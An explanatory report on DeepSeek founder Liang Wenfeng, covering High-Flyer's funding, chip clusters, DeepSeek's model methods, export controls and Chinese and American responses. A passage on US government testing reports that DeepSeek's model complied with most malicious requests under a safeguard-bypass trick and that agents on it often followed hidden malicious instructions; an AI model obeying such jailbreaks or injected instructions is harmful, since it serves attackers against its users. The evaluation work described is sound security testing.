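# Liang Wenfeng, founder of DeepSeek: fortune, state recognition and views on AGI

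## From a trading fund to an AI laboratory, 2008 to 2024

Liang Wenfeng, born in 1985 in the southern Chinese city of Zhanjiang, founded DeepSeek, an AI laboratory in Hangzhou. He paid for it with earnings from High-Flyer, a quantitative fund (one that trades by computer models instead of human judgement) that he had started with two university classmates. DeepSeek's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do.

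Liang became one of the few fund managers AI policymakers need to know about because his fund had bought thousands of advanced AI chips before the United States restricted their sale to China, and his laboratory gave its models away. The US and Chinese governments both responded after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

### How High-Flyer made its money

Liang studied electronic engineering at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou and stayed for a master's degree. According to Bloomberg's *Chinese quant whiz built DeepSeek*, he and two classmates began trading Chinese shares in 2008 with no experience at a foreign fund or financial institution. They tried several methods, including arbitrage (profiting from price gaps between related assets) and picking trades by judgement, before settling on a systematic approach in 2015.

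High-Flyer dates its use of machine learning to 2008, while Bloomberg reports that the founders first built a model on prices and trading volumes and tried machine learning only in 2016. The two accounts probably differ less than they seem to, since High-Flyer also describes its programs before October 2016 as mainly linear models and "traditional machine learning". On 21 October 2016, the fund took its first share position chosen by deep learning, a method in which a many-layered neural network learns patterns directly from data. That model ran on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. By the end of 2017, almost all of the fund's strategies used AI models.

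Accounts also disagree on High-Flyer's founding year. The firm runs two fund managers registered with the Chinese industry association, one in Zhejiang since 2015 and one in Ningbo since 2016. Most accounts give 2015. Benzinga's *DeepSeek's hedge fund owner had multiple top projects* gives February 2016 and places the founding in Ningbo, so it seems to describe the second manager.

A linear model adds up the separate effect of each factor, such as a share's recent price or volume. A neural network can also learn how factors interact, for example that heavy trading means something different when a price is rising than when it is falling. High-Flyer's chief executive, Simon Lu, told an interviewer in 2020 that the new tool found both new factors and non-linear connections of this kind. According to a company brochure from that year, the flagship product beat its benchmark, the CSI 500 share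 index, by 120 percentage points over three years. By 2021 the fund managed more than 90 billion yuan according to Bloomberg, or more than 100 billion according to Yicai Global (2025). It was the first Chinese quantitative fund to pass 100 billion, according to WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*.

In December 2021, after record falls at some of its funds, High-Flyer told investors "We feel deeply guilty" and explained that its AI had mistimed trades during large market swings. It stopped taking new money. Three months later, its marketing head advised clients who could not stand volatility to withdraw, which fund companies rarely do. In 2024, it began winding down products that bet on both rising and falling prices.

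Bloomberg put High-Flyer's remaining assets at around 60 billion yuan in January 2025, and WIRED gave a similar figure of about $8 billion. But a month later, a member of High-Flyer's marketing staff put them at "over" 20 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global. The lower figure may cover only part of the group. Either way, Benzinga is wrong to say that the fund lost over a third of its investors' money, because assets also shrink when clients withdraw, and High-Flyer had asked some clients to do so.

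A fund's assets belong to its clients. Its owners earn fees, usually about 1% of assets each year plus about 20% of any gains, the rates used in Aigazine's *DeepSeek founder's hedge fund delivers 57% returns*. For example, a fund managing 60 billion yuan at those rates would collect a management fee of 600 million yuan even in a year with no gains. If its investments gained 10%, it would also collect a performance fee of 1.2 billion, for a total of 1.8 billion before salaries, computers and tax. Liang held 55% of the company and 99% of the votes, according to a Reuters report by Baptista based on Chinese corporate records, so he owned more than half of what remained after expenses and decided almost alone how to spend it. High-Flyer also sold directly to investors, which Liang said made it more profitable than rivals of the same size.

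### Ten thousand chips

At High-Flyer's peak in 2021, a 1% fee would have brought in about 1 billion yuan a year, the same amount the firm spent on its second computing cluster.

Liang told the Chinese outlet Waves that the build-up was gradual, from one card at first to 100 by 2015, 1,000 by 2019 and then 10,000. The first cluster, Fire-Flyer 1, cost about 200 million yuan, held 1,100 processors and went into service in 2020. High-Flyer retired it after eighteen months. Fire-Flyer 2, built in 2021, held about 10,000 Nvidia A100s, then the leading chips for training AI models.

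The second cluster was cheap for its size. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a paper that lists Liang among its authors, compares it with a cluster built from Nvidia's own packaged servers. High-Flyer used the version of the A100 that plugs into a standard slot, and gave each server of eight chips one network card where Nvidia's design has nine. Each server delivered about 83% of the performance for 60% of the price. The cluster also used 122 network switches instead of 1,320, which helped bring the cost of the whole system down to about half. The design made more work for the programmers, who had to write their own software to move data between chips without delays.

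Liang said High-Flyer wanted so much computing power because he was curious about what AI could do, and that a few cards would have been enough for investing alone. High-Flyer's own timeline also gives a more ordinary reason, that its trading models had outgrown single machines. Both may be true. In one year of Fire-Flyer 2's operation, 27% of the processor hours went to research support on capacity that would otherwise have been idle, which suggests the cluster was larger than the fund needed. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) repeats a business partner's recollection from the *Financial Times*. The partner said "we didn't take him seriously" and remembered Liang as a "very nerdy guy" who talked about a 10,000-chip cluster but could not explain what it was for.

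A year after the purchase, on 26 August 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the A100, or its successor the H100, to China, according to the company filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*. TechTarget's *Nvidia now needs special license to export AI chips to China* reported that the government's stated concern was military use. Broader rules followed on 7 October, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced limits on China's ability to buy or make high-end chips. These export controls recur throughout the rest of Liang's story. Washington has changed them often since; the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists the details up to 2025.

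The controls applied to new shipments and did not affect the A100s High-Flyer already had. ChatGPT's release that November led every large Chinese technology company to look for the same hardware. Yu (2023) reported in *The Madness of High-Flyer* that, by May 2023, no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs, and that the industry considered 10,000 A100s the minimum for training a large model from scratch. High-Flyer already had that many, and Liang said it had tested and planned for the new chip early, while some cloud companies waited until customers asked for it in 2022.

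Whether DeepSeek later had many more chips is guesswork. The analyst Dylan Patel estimated that it had more than 50,000 from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which came after the A100. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, claimed that it had 50,000 H100s but, as Baptista noted, offered no evidence. The two claims differ because the Hopper generation also includes the H800 and H20, weaker chips that Nvidia made for China under the rules. DeepSeek has acknowledged using both. A stock of H100s would mean that someone had evaded the controls.

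### DeepSeek and the question of outside money

High-Flyer announced in April 2023 that it would build large AI models, and in May it named the new group DeepSeek. The group became a registered company in July 2023, which is usually given as its founding date. Some of its first staff were on loan from the fund, which also paid for its research.

DeepSeek, often said to have refused outside investors, also faced reluctance from them in 2023. Liang told Waves that year that he was talking to possible funders, but that many venture capitalists were uneasy about research because they needed to sell their stakes and wanted products soon. Caixin's *How China's Quant Funds Became AI Incubators* (2025) reports that Chinese venture investors preferred simple business models, and that quantitative funds, which already had computers and mathematicians, ended up paying for AI research that others found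 too risky. By July 2024 Liang had stopped looking for funding and said he had no plans to raise money in the short term.

### The two interviews

Liang gave only two long interviews in this period, both to Waves, which published them in May 2023 and July 2024. In them he explained most of the reasoning behind DeepSeek.

Asked to make a commercial case, Liang said: "we probably can't, because it's not profitable". He compared the chip cluster to a piano, which a family buys because it can afford one and has people eager to play. He said that copying a published model would be cheap, but that research needs more computing power and better people because it takes many experiments and comparisons. This argument works only if the funder never asks for a return, and Liang, with 99% of High-Flyer's votes, was in effect his own funder. Outsiders can't verify his motive, but his conduct up to the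 second interview fits it, since DeepSeek was then the only one of China's seven leading model start-ups with no consumer product.

In 2023 Liang suspected that human thinking is essentially a process of language, and that a person who believes he is thinking is really "weaving language" in his head. If so, a system trained to predict text might develop into AGI, and large language models were the place to start. He presented this as a conjecture to test. By 2024 he had broadened DeepSeek's research to cover mathematics and code, multimodality (models that handle images and other media as well as text) and language. He said AGI might also require contact with the real world. Mathematics and code appealed to him because, as in the board game Go, a computer can check the answers, so a model can improve by practice without a human teacher. DeepSeek later trained R1 in much this way. Liang said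 AGI might take two, five or ten years, but would come "in our lifetimes".

DeepSeek publishes its models as open-weight, meaning that anyone may download and run the trained parameters (the billions of numbers a model learns). Liang calls this open source. One of two arguments for releasing models this way concerns competitors. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that when technologies are disruptive, "moats created by closed source are temporary", and that even OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. On this view, a company's lasting advantage lies in its staff and what they have learned together, which rivals cannot get by downloading its models.

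The weak point is the word "temporary". Later in the same interview, Liang said that Nvidia's chips contain no real secrets either, but that a rival needs so long to build a team and catch up that Nvidia's protection "remains quite wide". A company that sells access to its models could profit well from such a lead. DeepSeek did not need one because selling access was not its main aim.

The second part is about recruitment. Engineers enjoy seeing others build on their work, so a laboratory that publishes attracts better ones. The translations differ in important ways. In ChinaTalk's, Liang says that publishing does "not cost us anything"; the version Ma quotes makes the weaker claim that it does not "result in significant losses". ChinaTalk's also has openness earning "respect", where the Reuters profile in Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* uses "soft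 power", a term that suggests foreign policy. In all three, Liang calls open source a matter of culture more than of business. He also promised in 2024 that DeepSeek would not turn to closed models.

His remarks about China follow from the same idea. Liang thought the real gap between Chinese and American AI was between imitation and originality, rather than the one or two years people often cited, and that a country which only imitates stays behind however fast it works. He said Chinese companies had spent thirty years waiting for better hardware and software to arrive from the West and then making money from applications. They now had enough capital, he said, but lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people for research. Nobody on the team behind DeepSeek's second model had come back from overseas; most were recent graduates or doctoral students.

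"Money has never been the problem for us," Liang said in 2024. He said the problem was the ban on advanced chips. This was an overstatement, since he had been sounding out investors a year earlier, but he explained why chips mattered so much. He estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed twice the computing power of the best foreign ones because their model design and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they learned less from the same data, so they needed four times the computing power for the same result. A laboratory in this position can get more chips or use the ones it has more efficiently, and export controls had severely limited its ability to get more.

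### DeepSeek-V2 and the price war

DeepSeek released V2, the model that made its name in China, on 6 May 2024. Two design changes made it cheap to run. The first is a "mixture of experts". A language model handles text in tokens, pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word, and an ordinary model uses every parameter to process every token. V2 divides its most calculation-heavy layers into many small networks, called experts. For each token, a routing function scores the experts and picks the six with the highest scores, while a few shared experts process every token. V2 has 236 billion parameters, of which 21 billion, about 9%, run for any one token, according to *DeepSeek* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025). This reduces the amount of calculation, but all 236 billion parameters must still be held in memory.

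When a model's experts are spread over many chips, tokens must travel between them, which takes time. Mohanty (2025) explains in *The DeepSeek Series* that DeepSeek had to work with H800s, which exchange data slowly, so its engineers allowed each token to reach experts on only a few chips. The export rules that limited DeepSeek to these chips therefore had a small effect on the model's design.

The second change concerns memory. To write the next token, a model looks back at all the earlier ones, and for each it keeps two lists of numbers: a key, used to judge how relevant that token is, and a value, the information it contributes. Storing them saves working them out again, but the store grows with the length of the text. V2 stores a compressed version. If *h* is the model's internal representation of a token, then:

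- *c* = *W*₁*h* (compress, and store only *c*)
- *k* = *W*₂*c* and *v* = *W*₃*c* (rebuild the key and the value from *c* when needed)

Here *W*₁, *W*₂ and *W*₃ are tables of numbers fixed in training, and *c* is much shorter than the keys and values it replaces. A small extra key records the token's position. This looking-back step is called attention. Waves put the new method's memory use at 5 to 13% of standard attention's, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), on the model that followed, reports comparable performance. The idea came from a young researcher who had been studying how attention designs evolved, and a team then spent months making it work.

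DeepSeek charged 1 yuan per million tokens read and 2 yuan per million written for V2. Baidu's best model cost 120 yuan at the time, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*, which treats V2 as the trigger for the price cuts that followed. Lim's *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (2024) starts with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and leaves out DeepSeek. BusinessLIVE's *Chinese tech giants slash prices of language models* (2024) presents the cuts as part of a price war in cloud computing. Zheng's *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War* (2024) adds Tencent and iFlytek, the last companies to join.

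| May 2024 | Company and model | Yuan per million tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | DeepSeek-V2 | 1 read, 2 written | KrASIA |
| 11 | Zhipu GLM-3-Turbo | from 5 to 1 | KrASIA |
| 15 | ByteDance Doubao Pro | 0.8 | Lim |
| 21 | Alibaba Qwen-Long | from 20 to 0.5 | BusinessLIVE |
| 21 | Baidu Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | free | KrASIA |
| 22 | Tencent Hunyuan-Lite | free | Zheng |

The order of events supports Liang's account. He did not count Zhipu, which had cut the price of only an entry-level product, and named ByteDance as the first to match DeepSeek's price with a flagship model, after which the others had to cut their prices too. But the big companies also had their own reasons to do so, since they sell cloud services and a low-priced model attracts customers. Lee Kai-Fu, head of the start-up 01.AI, did not join the price cuts and kept his price at 20 yuan.

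Liang said he had not meant to start a price war and that DeepSeek had simply added a small margin to its costs. He believed the larger companies, whose costs were higher, were selling at a loss. KrASIA reports a gross margin of over 70% for High-Flyer's servers at their busiest, which is not small, but gross margin excludes research and most salaries. DeepSeek kept both techniques for V3, a 671-billion-parameter model released in December 2024, and then trained R1 on top of V3.

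## The response to R1 in Beijing and Washington, from January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 with open weights and under the MIT License, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before answering. OpenAI had shown four months earlier, with its o1 model, that this greatly improves results in mathematics and programming. OpenAI kept its training method private, while DeepSeek published its own.

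### How DeepSeek trained R1

The method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the laboratory's paper on the model, first describes a trial version called R1-Zero, which started from V3's base model and had no human-written solutions to copy. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the final answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 if they matched and 0 if they did not. For code, a program ran tests. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because a computer could not easily tell whether they were correct.

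The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training scored each one against the others:

*advantage* = (*reward* − *average reward of the group*) / *standard deviation of the group*

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of the right answers and lowers that of the wrong ones. The model learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong. DeepSeek's method saves memory and computation because it doesn't need the second network, about as large as the model, that the usual alternative uses to predict how well an answer will do.

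On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for secondary-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew longer, and it went back over its own steps, using words such as "wait" and "mistake" five to seven times as often. DeepSeek says nobody taught the model this behaviour, which is true of the reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek also acknowledges in the paper that V3's training text contained a lot of worked reasoning, so the model had seen the habit before.

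R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in several stages, starting with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for o1, but trailed o1 on a test of graduate-level science, with 71.5% against 75.7%.

### The $5.6 million claim and the market fall

The training cost in the headlines about R1 was for V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* had published it a month before R1's release. A revised version of the R1 paper gives the figures for R1. Both papers measure training in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) and assume a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

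| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Added for R1** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

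The V3 report states that its sum excludes earlier research and the experiments that tested the design. It also excludes salaries, and it counts a notional rent for the 2,048 H800 chips instead of their price. V3 learned some of its reasoning from an early model in the R1 series, but the table omits the cost of training that model. The $5.6 million is therefore a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the final run with the design already settled, but it is much less than DeepSeek spent on developing the model. Liang had told Waves in 2023 that research was expensive because of the experiments.

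On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost about $589 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any US company. The Nasdaq Composite fell 3.1%. The Reuters profile carried by Fidelity linked the fall to DeepSeek's free assistant and its claims of low cost. Investors feared that technology companies would need far fewer chips if good models were this cheap to train. Many compared the cost of one training run with American companies' budgets for data centres, which also pay for research and serving users. Nvidia's shares regained almost 9% the next day.

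### Two symposiums in Beijing

On the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang was at a meeting with China's premier, Li Qiang. According to Xinhua's *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025), the meeting was held to collect opinions on the government's annual report from experts, entrepreneurs and people in education, science, culture, health and sport. The state news agency's English account names none of these guests and reports their comments only as a group, so it does not show what Liang said. One such comment was that China's achievements of the previous year were "hard-won". Liang's presence became known through pictures from the state broadcaster CCTV. Reuters noted that he looked young in them beside the grey-haired academics and officials.

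Officials must have chosen the guests before R1 came out, and the meeting took place a week before the market fall. The invitation is therefore unlikely to have been a reward for R1, although some later coverage treated it as one. V2 and V3 had already made DeepSeek well known in China.

Xi Jinping's symposium with private companies on 17 February was a bigger political event. Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025) names six business leaders who spoke, from Huawei, BYD, New Hope, Will Semiconductor, Unitree Robotics and Xiaomi. Liang is not among them. Press reports placed him in the audience, along with Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. Porylo's *President Xi Meets With Tech Leaders* (2025) identifies Ma from CCTV footage.

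Ma's presence mattered because regulators had stopped the share sale of his finance company, Ant Group, in November 2020, at the start of a long crackdown on technology firms. Xi had last held such a meeting in November 2018. Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025) called the 2025 meeting a strong signal meant to restore confidence. Loeb & Loeb's *Xi's Messages From Private Enterprise Symposium* (2025) asked in its subtitle whether the crackdown was over.

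According to the translation in Sinocism's *Xi Jinping emphasized at the private enterprise symposium* (2025), Xi said that the party's basic policies on private business "cannot and will not change", and he promised easier financing and fewer arbitrary fines and inspections. He also warned that companies of every kind would be punished for breaking the law, and asked entrepreneurs to serve the nation. Five of the six speakers ran companies that make chips, cars, robots or electronics, which suggests that Beijing most wanted to encourage this kind of private business.

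Neither Xinhua account gave Liang a title, a post or an honour. Official bodies showed their approval of DeepSeek more directly by using its models. In February 2025, the three state-owned telecoms operators added R1 to their cloud services, and the Futian district of Shenzhen began using 70 "AI employees" based on DeepSeek for office tasks. Open weights made this easy, since an office could run the model on its own machines without signing a contract with DeepSeek.

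A year later, in his work report of 5 March 2026, Li Qiang listed among the government's achievements that Chinese large models led the world's open-source ecosystem (National Bureau of Statistics of China, 2026). He named no company in that sentence, although DeepSeek had done more than any other to make the claim plausible.

### Reported limits on travel and investors

The evidence for state control over DeepSeek's staff comes from unnamed people speaking to the press. In March 2025 the technology publication The Information reported that High-Flyer was holding the passports of key employees, especially researchers, to prevent them from leaving China without approval. According to The Decoder, it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had imposed this restriction. The Decoder also reported that officials in Zhejiang were screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's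 managers. NDTV's *DeepSeek asks staff not to leave China, takes away passports* adds that Xi's government had labelled DeepSeek a "national treasure", but cites no official who used the phrase.

Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that the travel limits had spread. According to the summary in Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026), people doing "advanced AI work" at private companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. The limits covered founders and executives as well as researchers, so they could apply to Liang himself, though the report did not make clear how officials chose whom to restrict. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* calls the restrictions informal and says they began at DeepSeek "earlier this year". That date is probably wrong, given the reports from March 2025.

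The two sets of reports are consistent, and passport controls were already common for academics and managers of state companies. The 2026 report makes a stronger claim about the state's role than the earlier one, because it refers to approval by "relevant authorities".

### Washington and the argument over export controls

President Donald Trump said on 27 January that DeepSeek's release "should be a wake-up call for our industries". He also called cheaper AI a good thing because American companies could get the same results for less money. Others in Washington argued about whether R1 showed that the export controls had failed.

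Critics of the American export controls could point out that DeepSeek had trained V3 and R1 on H800s, the weaker chips that the 2022 rules allowed, and had nearly matched the best American reasoning model. The limits on those chips had also led its engineers to find more efficient methods. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls "a failure" in May 2025. He argued that they had cost American companies sales while encouraging China to build its own chips. Nvidia had an obvious interest in selling to China, but that does not make his argument wrong.

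Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, made the main opposing case in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He wrote that the cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, so its low cost was close to the trend. Laboratories also tend to spend such savings on training better models. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips, perhaps by 2026 or 2027, and thought export controls could stop China from getting that many. DeepSeek could buy H800 chips legally until Washington restricted their export in October 2023. Amodei also had an interest in the matter, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek.

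The two sides disagree about whether efficient methods replace chips or make each chip more valuable. DeepSeek's openness supports Amodei on this question, because a rival with ten times the chips can read the same papers and use the same methods. Liang's 2024 statement that his problem was the chip ban, not money, also supports Amodei. Huang's point about Chinese chipmakers is harder to answer, because it is about the effects of the controls over many years, which can't be determined by comparing models in 2025.

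### Did DeepSeek copy American models?

Within days of the market fall, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It is a standard technique, and DeepSeek used it openly to pass R1's abilities to six smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. But OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its outputs to build competing models. OpenAI did not publish its evidence at the time.

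DeepSeek replied in the revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper that V3's base model was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. Some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", so the model may have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly, but DeepSeek says it did not include those answers on purpose. For R1's later training, the paper describes about 600,000 reasoning examples generated by an earlier version of R1 and about 200,000 others, largely from V3's training process.

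This is a substantial answer, but it does not fully address the accusation. OpenAI suspected people linked to DeepSeek of extracting large amounts of data through its paid service. The paper's explicit denial about OpenAI's outputs concerns the base model's training text, which DeepSeek gathered from the web.

In February 2026, Anthropic made a more specific charge in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, accusing DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed some 150,000 of these, about 1%, to DeepSeek and the rest to the other two laboratories. Even if the charge is right, the exchanges can't explain R1, which Anthropic's account does not cover.

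### Measures against DeepSeek by name

The first bans applied to government devices. In January 2025, the US Navy and NASA told staff not to use DeepSeek. Texas banned it from state devices on 31 January, and New York and Virginia followed in February. That month, two members of the House of Representatives, Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood, introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. The defence act that Trump signed in December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove AI made by either of Liang's companies, DeepSeek and High-Flyer.

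In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee accused DeepSeek of sending American users' data to China, censoring answers to suit the Communist Party and using restricted Nvidia chips, and said it had probably distilled American models. The charge about data applies to DeepSeek's own app and website. Running a downloaded copy of the model in the United States does not send data to DeepSeek, and the bans on the app do not cover that use.

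Federal testers examined the models themselves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025, reported that:

- the best American model solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity than DeepSeek's best;
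- one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance;
- DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, against 8% for the American models;
- AI agents built on that model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, concluded that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The security results matter most to companies that build products on DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek's own service uses V3 to review conversations for risky content, but a company that downloads the weights has to add its own filter.

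CAISI's second evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), was more favourable on cost, finding V4 cheaper to run than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but put it about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. The difference came mainly from the choice of tests. V4 scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics benchmarks, close to the best American models. On a private programming test that DeepSeek could not have prepared for, it scored 44%, against 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

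To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*))

Here *θᵢ* is the model's ability and *δⱼ* is the task's difficulty. On CAISI's published scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task were about 12 times as high. The eight-month gap therefore made a large difference on hard tasks. On a task that V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

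CAISI also found that Chinese models in general lag American ones by roughly eight months. That fits Amodei's view that controls hold China back, though nobody can measure how large the gap would be without them.

### Rules and warnings that reach beyond DeepSeek

The chip rules apply by country and by where a company has its headquarters, so they affect DeepSeek without naming it. On 15 January 2026, the Commerce Department began to review sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States and proof that American buyers have enough supply. Applicants must also tell the Bureau of Industry and Security which remote users in China, or owned by Chinese companies, will have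 access to the chips.

The bureau then tightened the rules on chips outside China. On 31 May it confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply a Chinese company's foreign branches, a requirement that Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) traces to November 2023. Chinese laboratories could still rent chips in data centres abroad owned by other companies. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

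Congress had also widened its attention from DeepSeek to Chinese open-weight models in general. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, released a joint report, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). They compared the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at great expense. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the examples of companies using the models were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

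IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb used customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that it would need six months to replace one of them. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that open-weight release is "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence" and that "the monetization phase has begun". Li Qiang's praise for open models in March 2026 shows that Beijing valued the result. But Liang had already chosen open release by 2024, partly to attract engineers, so the committee's conclusion describes state policy after R1 better than it explains DeepSeek's original decision.

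## What Liang told investors about AGI in May 2026

On 20 May 2026, Liang spoke for nearly four hours in a private online meeting with investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. The talk is his fullest known statement of his views since the two Waves interviews. The host asked the investors not to record the screen or pass on figures. A transcript spread across the Chinese internet in July.

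### How reliable the transcript is

DeepSeek has not confirmed the text. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, wrote that Bloomberg had not verified it and that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The best evidence that it is genuine comes from two reporters at China's National Business Daily. 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, checked their copy with an institution that had invested in DeepSeek. The institution told them that the meeting took place in May and that the content was genuine. Liang was reportedly frustrated by the leak, after which DeepSeek paused a second funding round. His frustration is also consistent with the text being genuine, though a fake could have frustrated him too.

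The wording is less reliable than the general content. 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), a copy posted by a Chinese business site, carries a warning that software transcribed the audio, AI then edited the result, and names and numbers may be wrong. The copy clearly contains errors. For example, it has Liang calling "not open-sourcing" a concession to others, which makes no sense in context. Another Chinese copy has "open-sourcing", as does elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), a set of 52 quotations that a Chinese outlet of that name gathered from several sources.

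A second error changes the meaning of Liang's forecast about matching rival models. An investor asked about catching up with "Office" and "MILES" or "MIS", but seems to have meant Opus and Mythos, two Anthropic models. The names sound similar, and the question was about matching a rival's coding agent. If so, Liang thought DeepSeek was fairly certain to match Opus, while matching Mythos was only a goal. The Low Down, a newsletter that translated the questions and answers into English, explains the second name as DeepSeek's own training software.

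Most of the published versions seem to come from the same document, so their agreement does not show that it is accurate. Quotations published elsewhere may be partly independent, and they match it on the main points. The transcript is therefore a fair guide to Liang's arguments, but individual numbers and names in it are unreliable.

### From reasoning to robots

Liang started from the view that current AI already outperforms people when it has complete instructions and all the background to a task, but that in practice nobody can supply all of that. He gave the example of asking someone to fetch a colleague, "Xiao Wang". An employee who has spent two months at the company knows who that is, while an AI has to be told who Xiao Wang is, what his job is, where he sits and how to approach him. In Liang's view, an AI that could spend two months learning the company, as a new employee does, could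 replace workers generally.

He described progress towards AGI as a staircase on which each step uses the ones below it:

1. **Chain of thought**, the step of 2025. This is R1's kind of written reasoning. Liang said it had taken AI past the best people at competition mathematics and programming, and had then reached its limit without producing AGI.
2. **Agents**, the step of 2026. The model uses its reasoning to carry out tasks with software. Liang expected agents to reach a limit too, still unable to replace an employee.
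3. **Continual learning**, the next step. The model keeps acquiring knowledge and skill in use, without being retrained.
4. **Self-improvement.** A model that can learn in this way can do everything people can do, including the research that produces its successor.
5. **Embodied intelligence**, meaning robots that do housework and care for the elderly.

Liang said he chose this order because it is the easiest. Each stage supplies tools for the next, so by the time DeepSeek reaches robots, its models should be able to do most of the work. He thought robots were unavoidable in the end, because ordinary people need food, housing and transport, and a computer can't provide the labour for those.

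Liang told investors that no laboratory in the world had found a method that works for the third step, and that DeepSeek had many promising ideas but had not made any of them work. He called the search a "lucky dip" and said it needed few chips and no large project, only many people thinking about the problem. DeepSeek's way of working suits this kind of search. Liang said assigned work should take up no more than half of an employee's time, and that researchers could spend the rest on whatever interested them.

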